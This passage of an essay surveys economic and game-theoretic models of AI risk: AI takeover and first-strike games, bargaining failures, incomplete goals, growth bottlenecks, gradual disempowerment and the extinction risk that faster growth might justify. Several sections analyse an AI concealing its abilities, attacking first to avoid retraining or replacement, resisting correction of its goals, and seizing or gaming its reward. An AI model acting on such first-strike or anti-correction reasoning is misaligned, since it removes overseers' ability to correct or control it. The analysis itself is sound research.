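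The same difficulty arises with anything else that people use up. Alice hires Betty partly because she can't turn Betty's food and office into more hours of her own time, but an AI might be able to turn farmland into power stations and data centres. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade while both exist, but not that the AI would gain more from trade than from taking the land.

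Thompson makes a more optimistic case, using an AI that cares nothing for people but wants their zinc to make paperclips. He lets it become too strong for any government to punish and gives people nowhere to flee. It can still choose between taking everything once, which leaves people with little reason to produce more, and taxing them for ever. Let S be what it gets from taking everything, s what it gets in each later period, and T the tax it could collect every period. If δ is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one, it taxes people when

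δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival, and the AI is also impatient.

This depends on T being larger than s, meaning that the AI loses income if it ruins the people who produce that income. If it could replace them with machines that yielded 50 units a period, it would get more by taking everything, both immediately and later, so patience wouldn't lead it to trade instead. A patient AI might accept lower income for some years while it built the machines. Thompson considers an AI that no longer needs human goods and suggests that people might bribe it to limit the harm it causes, though it isn't clear what they would bribe it with.

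He argues that even if an AI had only one chance to steal, people could deter it by producing just enough to live on unless it paid them in advance, since it can't take zinc that doesn't exist yet. He adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial Africa. The threat works for things people have yet to produce, but not for land or air, which would be there whether or not people cooperated.

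### Why they might fight when a deal would be better

Two sides may be unable to avoid a war even if both would lose from it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer. In his example, two sides must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

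Private information can prevent a deal. If both sides are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. They can't settle the disagreement by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or to hide how it plans to fight. An AI that concealed its abilities would create the same problem.

Fearon's other explanation is that neither side can commit to keeping a deal. Suppose whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side, and they can't both have $60 out of $100. In general, peace breaks down when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since even the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. But people fear that an AI could eliminate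 its rival in one blow, which no army in 1914 could have done to another country.

A commitment problem also arises when one side is getting stronger. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of beating an AI today but only a 20% chance in ten years, and fighting would cost them $20 either way. Fighting is worth $70 to them now but will be worth nothing in ten years, so the AI won't have to concede anything then. Today it would promise them $75 for ever, but nobody could enforce the promise later. If people care mostly about the long run, they attack now, even though both sides would prefer the promised split. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down in several kinds of conflict. Rapid progress in AI would be a shift of this kind.

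Salib and Goldstein build their game on similar reasoning. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company will want to retrain or replace one whose goals differ from its own. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to attack first. In the game, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. If both ignore each other, they get 3,000 each. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and in particular on a surprise attack against a peaceful opponent yielding more than peace.

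Humans and AIs can't resolve the conflict by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they can trade with people in small, enforceable deals. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. They argue that a right not to be deleted wouldn't work as well, because it would benefit AIs at people's expense, and people would be tempted to withdraw it.

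They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally mean more rounds of trade. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for a fraction d less than the one before, trade that lasts forever is worth 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. Above that, no number of rounds is enough. If a round is one day's trade, cooperation can survive a discount of about 20% a year. If a round is a year's trade, the limit is 0.06% a year. The fraction d also has to include the chance that trade will end, so an AI that expects to be able to manage without people soon has much less reason to keep the peace.

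Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Suppose the two sides choose only once, at the start, and a side that cooperates and gets attacked receives nothing. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate, but if it is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible, and hope that legal rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

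Repetition keeps the peace in Salib and Goldstein's game because trade is worth more than what either side could seize. Fearon argues that repeated dealing can't make two gunslingers safe if each would most like to shoot the other in the back, since a dead man can't retaliate in the next round. This doesn't refute Salib and Goldstein, because Fearon's gunslingers lose nothing when the other dies, while the survivor in their game loses a valuable trading partner. Repetition would no longer keep the peace if people had nothing left to sell.

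There is some evidence that trade between human groups reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. However, these groups couldn't copy themselves or double their abilities in a year, as AIs might. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or reproduce themselves for roughly this reason, but AI companies make their systems more capable anyway.

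### Goals that leave something out

All of these models start with an AI whose goals conflict with ours, which raises the question of why a company would build one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show how this could happen if the AI's goal leaves out things people care about. In their model, people give a robot a goal that covers only some of the features of the world they value. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to reduce one feature to increase another, and it loses nothing by reducing those its goal leaves out. If it settles on a final state, the omitted features will be at their lowest possible level.

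Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each score starts at 5, for a total of 20, and can't fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.

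Their main theorem covers much worse losses. It gives conditions under which pursuing *any* fixed, incomplete goal eventually lowers people's welfare below any chosen level. States of the world that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the website example, the damage stops at 14 because the scores can't go below zero. If the omitted feature were breathable air, people would die well before it reached its minimum. As in a gradual loss of control, this can happen without an attack.

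The theorem doesn't show that the omitted feature will be human survival. A developer could include survival but forget freedom, and people would then survive but live badly. The result also depends on the robot optimising the same goal without limit. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the website, people gain at first and lose only later, so a system that stopped early could be useful.

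They offer two remedies. The robot could leave everything outside its goal as it found it, although that is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what matters. Or people could keep revising the goal as the world changes, which works if the robot doesn't waste resources or move faster than they can react. The robot also has to allow the revisions. An AI that expects to lose from a change to its goal has a reason to prevent it, and the conflict Salib and Goldstein describe starts there.

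### Whether a superintelligence would hold itself back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligence would have a control problem of its own. He models an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could make far more of them if it controlled all the world's resources, but it isn't good at gaining power, so it would need to switch on another AI that is. The new AI would want power rather than paperclips, and might take the resources for itself. Under certain assumptions about how AIs improve themselves, the first AI therefore decides not to switch it on. Gans also finds conditions under which the takeover goes ahead.

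A familiar worry is that people can't control something smarter than themselves, and Gans argues that an AI might not be able to either. His argument depends on power coming from a separate agent with different goals. The paperclip AI wouldn't face this problem if it could learn to seize power without changing what it wanted, or run copies of itself that shared its goal. It would also stop holding back if it solved the alignment problem, which a superintelligence might do before people could. Thompson assumes that his AI can control its helpers because he wants to examine the harder case.

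The AI's restraint also wouldn't protect people from an AI that somebody had designed to seek power. In a column for general readers, *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans suggests that the humans who build such systems may be the greater existential threat. People don't always show the restraint he expects of the AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies are racing to build more capable AI systems even though nobody knows how to make them reliably pursue the goals people want. An AI might take the same risk if it feared losing to a rival.

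## Growth models, and whether catastrophe needs an economic explosion

Many economists doubt that AI will soon be strong enough to beat everyone, or rich enough not to need anyone, because they don't expect it to change the economy quickly. If machines can't yet run a warehouse or get a drug approved without people, it seems early to worry about them replacing humanity. Economists have worked out in detail why growth might stay slow, but they have written much less about why slow growth would keep people safe.

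### Weak links

Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and doing one of them brilliantly doesn't make up for failing at another. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of this takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to growth. If Y_i is the output of task i, total output in a simplified version of their model is

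Y = (average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. When it is 1/2, the formula becomes a harmonic mean:

Y = 1/(average of 1/Y_i).

Suppose output on every task starts at 1, and AI then performs half the tasks infinitely well. For those tasks 1/Y_i falls to zero, and for the rest it stays at 1, so its average is one half and total output only doubles. If AI performs 90% of the tasks infinitely well, total output rises tenfold.

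The answer depends heavily on σ and on what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. The table shows the factor by which output grows. In the last two columns, people start out doing all the tasks, and those whom AI displaces spread evenly over the tasks that remain.

| Tasks AI performs infinitely well | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1/2, people move | σ = 0.2, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
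| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.4 | 16 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 | 10,000 | 316 |

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones has calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2 and the output of the other tasks doesn't change. If the displaced people took up other work, output would more than double on the table's assumptions.

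Computers are the best evidence that bottlenecks are strong. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Prices also fell so quickly that the share of American output paid to information technology is still below 5%. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so even an unlimited free supply would make the country only about 2% richer.

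### How fast the bottlenecks might give way

In a February 2026 talk, Jones described two scenarios. In one, AI agents automate most coding within a decade and become billions of virtual research assistants. They invent better chips and robots, the robots take over physical work, and growth rises substantially within 25 years. In the other, AI is business as usual. Earlier inventions didn't raise America's long-run growth rate of about 2%, but they may have kept it from falling, and AI might do the same for a while longer.

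The model he built with Tonetti contains both forces. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but the remaining human tasks slow growth. Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060, though growth explodes only once machines can do the last human tasks.

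These dates could easily change. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they estimated which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". A seminar summary by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts explosive growth 75 years away, while the March version of the paper includes the case in which it takes about 35. Before the March revision, the abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) put the gain in output at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

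Critics think the model is cautious because of what it leaves out. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that a growth economist would have recognised the model's basic parts ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve all tasks together, although companies have every reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, but concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

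Cowen expects something closer to business as usual. He forecasts an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, the top of the quarter-to-half-point range he guessed at in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). Cowen (2025) gives several reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the regulator still has to approve them. Slow sectors such as government and universities grow as a share of the economy while the efficient ones get cheaper. And where people and AI work together, people soon become the weakest part of the team, so most of the extra intelligence is wasted. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that AI can do without collaborating with anyone.

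### The case for explosive growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, with the research group Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain conditions are met.

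In the 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, discuss what would follow from AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

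Besiroglu starts from a standard theory in which output depends on capital, labour and ideas. Twice as many factories and workers should produce twice as much. More people also have more ideas, and since everyone can use an idea at once, output more than doubles. For most of history, a richer world could feed more people, who had more ideas and made it richer still. Besiroglu thinks this loop weakened in the twentieth century because human populations can't grow by more than a few percent a year. Companies can multiply AI workers as fast as they can build chips, so the loop could start again.

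Clancy answers with a model in which invention is like an assembly line, where every task has to be done. Because discoveries get harder, each task needs 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they free provide those hours, and growth stays at 2%. This fits the twentieth century, when people automated a great deal of work but growth didn't speed up. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

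Besiroglu replies that partial automation can still have a large effect. With three quarters of tasks automated, he thinks ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human labour. The disagreement is largely about σ. In the harmonic mean, three times as many digital workers would be enough. If σ is 0.2, no number of them can double output until people move to the tasks that aren't automated. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, also uses a single constant σ, although its documentation says the real pattern is probably richer and changes over time. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which AI does most of the thinking.

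Much of the rest of the debate concerns practical obstacles. Clancy expects a "billion little bottlenecks", such as the time it takes to grow crops and run drug trials, licensing requirements for professions, and people's liking for human performers. Besiroglu thinks a much richer society would find ways around many of these, for instance by testing dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy replies that each solution is speculative and that explosive growth needs many of them to work. By the end, Besiroglu considered any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% reasonable.

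The feedback might first become strong in AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for this. If doubling total research effort quadruples the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, each round of progress adds more than enough researchers to produce the next, and research accelerates. If the same doubling adds only 41%, each round adds too few, and progress slows. More capable AI raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but efficiency determines how many researchers the chips can run. Progress also stalls if the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. This loop could run inside a few companies for some time before it had much effect on GDP.

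### Whether slow growth makes people safe

Balsinde concludes from the long delay that humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks. But Jones himself writes that weak links slow the benefits and "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. A blog post by Future Economist similarly argues that people get most of the gains only after automating every task in a chain, while harm can come from AI's first, limited uses.

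Under a harmonic mean, damaging a few tasks can lower output far more than improving them can raise it. If every task starts with a productivity of 1, making a tenth of them infinitely productive raises output by 11%, while cutting the productivity of the same tenth by 90% lowers output by 47%. Jones's examples of such damage are a bad actor using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. An AI that was superhuman at software might add only 2% to GDP, yet somebody could still use it for either attack, so Cowen could be right about growth but wrong about danger.

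But wrecking an economy is much less than killing everyone or taking permanent control. A takeover also requires many steps and has weak links. As Noah Smith's point about mines and robot factories implies, an AI that killed people before robots could replace them would cut off its own supplies. Weak links therefore give such an AI a reason to keep people alive, much the same reason as in the models of trade, and they protect against a takeover for as long as they last.

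Cowen's bottlenecks protect people less well from someone who doesn't care what happens afterwards. A terrorist with an engineered virus doesn't need a working economy once the virus has spread, and neither does an AI whose goal doesn't require it to survive. Many of the bottlenecks also come from the need for permission and cooperation, such as a drug company's wait for regulatory approval, which an attacker wouldn't seek. Attackers do face physical obstacles, such as getting materials and making a weapon work, but a growth model can't show how hard those are.

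The protection could also end abruptly. Besiroglu argues that difficult bottlenecks delay an explosion and then make it sharper, because automating the last tasks releases the productivity those tasks were holding back. An AI would become able to manage without people at about the same time. Thirty years of 2.5% growth would then be poor evidence that the next year was safe, though people could use those years to prepare.

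Clancy doubts more generally that reasoning alone, even with mathematical models, can reveal much about situations nobody has experienced. If so, intelligence is less powerful than people assume, and a superintelligence might change the world less than either optimists or pessimists expect. He applies this doubt to economists' forecasts as well as to AI, which makes his position more consistent than most. His argument is weaker against an AI that can experiment, since people have changed the world with inventions whose consequences they couldn't predict.

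### How people could lose control without an explosion

A gradual loss of control doesn't need explosive growth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere, and companies that ignore both tend to fail. If AI does the work, most people no longer get their income from wages, and they lose influence as workers and as customers.

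The same thing could happen to states. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. Even the milder outcome would count as doom if it were irreversible.

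Standard economic models can express part of this. In the February version of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do everything and rises towards 100% if some tasks always need people. In a baseline between these cases, it stays at about two thirds. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht stresses that the share falls to zero only under strict conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour without limit, which requires a further assumption he considers extreme. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share will probably approach zero anyway.

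Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced that share would make workers better off. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

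Labour's share isn't the whole of people's income either. Let s be labour's share, and k the fraction of capital income that reaches ordinary people through ownership or government payments. Their share of all income is

h = s + k(1 − s).

If k is one half and s falls from 60% to 5%, h falls from 80% to about 53%. If k is 1, people still receive everything. An economist could therefore recommend spreading ownership or paying a basic income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find a condition under which all national income goes to the owners of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income as a remedy.

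Kulveit and colleagues object that k depends on a state that enforces people's property rights and keeps paying them, and that the state has less reason to do so as s falls. A model would have to make k depend on s to capture this, but models of wages usually take ownership and taxes as given. A basic income could make things worse by giving the government economic power over citizens who no longer had any over it. The tax on AI use proposed in *Position* (2026) has the same problem, since it would make the state depend on AI revenue.

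The oil comparison doesn't settle how strongly k depends on s. *Position* describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is at best an exaggeration for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund for its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and to staff its army, so it can't show what a state would do if it didn't need people for either.

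In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks this story is too smooth, because it contains feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, vote and sometimes riot, and Jedlička thinks the fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI policing could make protest ineffective. That is plausible late in the process, but much less so early on, when governments still need workers and soldiers. If weak links slow the process, people have longer to act while they still have leverage.

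Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe, but they propose measuring such things as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People could check those figures long before any catastrophe, whereas most accounts of doom offer no such early test.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 a gloomier story about AI and jobs frightened investors. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the financial newsletter Citrini Research with Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the opening, which OODA Loop reprinted, and deny that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction".

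The crash comes from a loop. Companies replace office workers with AI, and their profits rise. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and replace more of their own staff to save money. Machines don't buy holidays or restaurant meals, so nothing makes up for the lost spending. Former high earners then struggle to pay their mortgages, software companies default on their loans, and the losses spread through the financial system.

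Bloomberg partly blamed the essay for a fall in share prices, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm argued that the real crisis is ignorance of macroeconomics.

The weak point in the loop is what happens to the money companies save. If a company replaces $100 of labour with $7 of AI, the other $93 stays in the economy. Mowshowitz expects competition to pass much of it on to customers as lower prices, leaving them with more to spend on other things. He also thinks there aren't enough chips for AI to spread that fast, and that any government would intervene. Cowen's reasons for expecting slow adoption also count against the timetable.

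Output can shrink only if the savings reach people who neither spend nor invest them. The economist Alex Imas works out when that could happen in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. In his simplest model, firms produce only what people want to buy, and output is

Y = b/(1 − c),

where b is the spending that people do whatever their income, and c is the average fraction of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents and owners 20 cents. At first labour gets 60% of income, so c is 0.62. With b at 38, output is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers c to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise b, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52.

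With those numbers, output would shrink at any labour share below about 57%. But if cheaper goods raised b to 80 instead of 40, output wouldn't fall even with a labour share of zero. The result therefore depends mainly on whether people run out of things to want. Imas doubts that they would, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games.

The simple model also leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, he finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump, and that interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to raise it that much. He still considers negative growth unlikely, because automation would probably be gradual and governments would respond, perhaps with a fund that gave everyone a stake in capital. He expects weak demand to hold growth back, and warns that many people could be much worse off even while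 GDP grew.

Citrini's story and gradual disempowerment also differ on investment. If owners let their money sit idle, the economy crashes, people notice and governments act. If AI companies spend it on data centres, power stations and more AI, demand holds up and GDP keeps rising while people's share of it shrinks. The boom could be more dangerous than the crash, which would be painful but recoverable.

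Mowshowitz mainly objects that financial writers treat a crash as the extreme risk from AI. He tries to take the scenario on its own terms, but writes that in the world it describes "we probably all die", even if developers solve alignment during 2026. He doesn't argue for that in detail there, and someone who expects slow automation can reject the scenario's premise. But an investor who accepts the premise grants that AI could do most office work by 2028, and would need a separate reason to think unemployment is the worst AI could cause.

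## Models of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify

If transformative AI would bring both the growth its builders promise and some chance of killing everyone, people would have to decide how large a chance is worth taking. Economists can work on that question without knowing how the AI would kill people or how likely it is to, because governments already weigh money against lives when they build roads or regulate pollution. The models by Chad Jones and by Growiec and Prettner both treat the probability of doom as given. The largest risk worth taking in these models ranges from about one in 90,000 to more than one in three, depending mostly on how much people gain from becoming richer.

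### The indifference condition

Let W₀ be the value of the future without the AI, W_A its value with the AI if everyone survives, and p the chance that the AI kills everyone as soon as people switch it on. If extinction is worth zero, a planner who maximises expected welfare accepts the AI when

(1 − p) × W_A > W₀.

The highest acceptable risk is the one that makes the two sides equal:

p* = 1 − W₀/W_A.

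An AI that made the future 25% more valuable would justify an extinction risk of up to 20%, and one that doubled its value would justify up to 50%. This risk is the chance of extinction if people build the AI. A p(doom) is usually lower because it also includes the possibility that nobody builds it.

How much risk is justified therefore depends on how far W_A can exceed W₀. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, which limits the gain. If people already enjoy 90% of the highest possible utility, even infinite wealth can't justify a risk above 10%. When θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

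A modeller who assigns extinction a utility of zero must also decide how much better present life is than no life at all. Risk aversion describes only how the utility curve bends, so the modeller needs some other fact to set the curve's height.

### Jones's thought experiment

In the film *Oppenheimer*, physicists worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then calculate that the chance is very small. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) asks how small that chance would have to be. His earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), works out an answer for AI.

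Jones sets the height of the curve using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which American agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

In his simplest model, people can run the AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a chance m of ending the world. If v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, another year of use is worthwhile as long as g exceeds m × v(c). People should therefore stop when

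v(c) = g/m.

Jones sets g at 10% and m at 1%, so the planner stops when v reaches 10. v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With log utility (θ = 1), v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. v reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner chooses a 33% chance of extinction.

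When θ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. The planner runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. When θ is 3, the accepted risk is 2%.

Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up", and a small change to them can change the planner's decision. If m is 2%, g/m is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even the planner with log utility never switches the AI on.

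Jones told his audience in San Francisco that there was "no way I would take a one in three chance", and concluded that log utility doesn't describe him. It probably doesn't describe most people either. The LessWrong post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5 and notes that investors who follow log utility take very large risks. But those measurements come from decisions about money, and nobody knows whether they apply to extinction.

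Richer and poorer people would also disagree about the gamble. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5, so they would want to run an AI with a g/m of 5, which the average American would refuse. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that poor countries might accept more risk for this reason. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be unusually willing to gamble, even though everyone else would die too if they lost.

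### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's richer model replaces the annual risk with a single risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, it keeps the AI permanently. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner accepts.

| Risk aversion (θ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
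|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The row for a θ of 2 is easy to check. Utility is 7 − 1/c, so present life scores 6 out of a possible 7. If r is the discount rate plus the death rate, minus the birth rate, welfare is

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Jones sets the discount rate, r, at 2%. Welfare is then 325 with 2% growth and 341.7 with 10% growth, so p*, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for the faster growth, is 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise welfare to 350 and p* to only 7.1%.

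Halving the death rate lowers r to 1.5%. The planner then values a steady stream of good years a third more highly, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became richer. Adding faster growth raises the justifiable risk to 29%. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones says he cares about not dying, whatever the cause, so he would accept some risk from AI to escape a larger risk from cancer and heart disease.

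Jones's published figures vary a little, but the pattern is the same in every version. In the Stanford article, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to "25 percent or even more"; in the working paper, it rises from 4.9% to 29%. The version published in *American Economic Review: Insights* is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a set of slides mostly about a separate paper on safety spending, summarizes that version. It puts the limit at 2% or less when θ is 2 or 3, and at about 25% if AI halves mortality. In the San Francisco talk, Jones gave 2% for a θ of 2 and 0.5% for a θ of 3. The later model discounts a person's own future and the lives of later generations at separate rates, which may account for some of the difference.

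The medical result assumes that without this AI the death rate would stay at 1% for ever, which favours the AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after 30 years anyway, then with θ at 2, welfare without the AI rises from 325 to about 388, and the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 15%. The acceptable risk would fall further if narrower AI systems, too limited to take over, could provide the same cures.

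*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people alive today, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, which could kill the patient or give them many more healthy years. The essay finds it plausible that people's life expectancy would be higher if superintelligence came reasonably soon. Even if that is true on average, an early arrival could still be bad for many people. Someone who is dying has little to lose from it, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait decades for the technology to become safer. They can't choose separately, because superintelligence would arrive for both at the same time.

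### How a takeover could go wrong

Jones treats extinction as a single event. Growiec and Prettner separate the steps that lead to it, and allow it to come long after a takeover. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. An AI that starts out aligned can still cause doom if it isn't corrigible, meaning it won't let its goals be changed when they turn out to be wrong, and the chance of that is p₄. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 19%.

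They describe five ways for the AI to fail after a takeover:

- It cares only about something unrelated to people, such as paperclips.
- Its idea of human consumption is too narrow and leaves out something vital, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. People might be safe until it discovers how to produce the rest without the missing part.
- Its idea of consumption is too wide and includes something deadly, such as a new drug that brings bliss and addiction.
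- Its goals are sound at first, but rapid growth has side effects that build up, and it can't revise its goals to deal with them. The side effects could be pollution or a rising danger of war, or the harm people suffer from having no purpose.
- It stops working, perhaps because it finds a way to reward itself without doing anything. By then people depend on machines that they can't run or repair.

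Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only after a takeover, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow it. This makes the choice starker than it might be. If people could keep control of the important decisions and still get 10% growth, they might reasonably turn down 30% growth under an AI they couldn't stop. The model does include an outcome in which AI arrives without taking over, but the welfare calculations weigh a takeover only against growth of 1.75% a year.

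### What Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept

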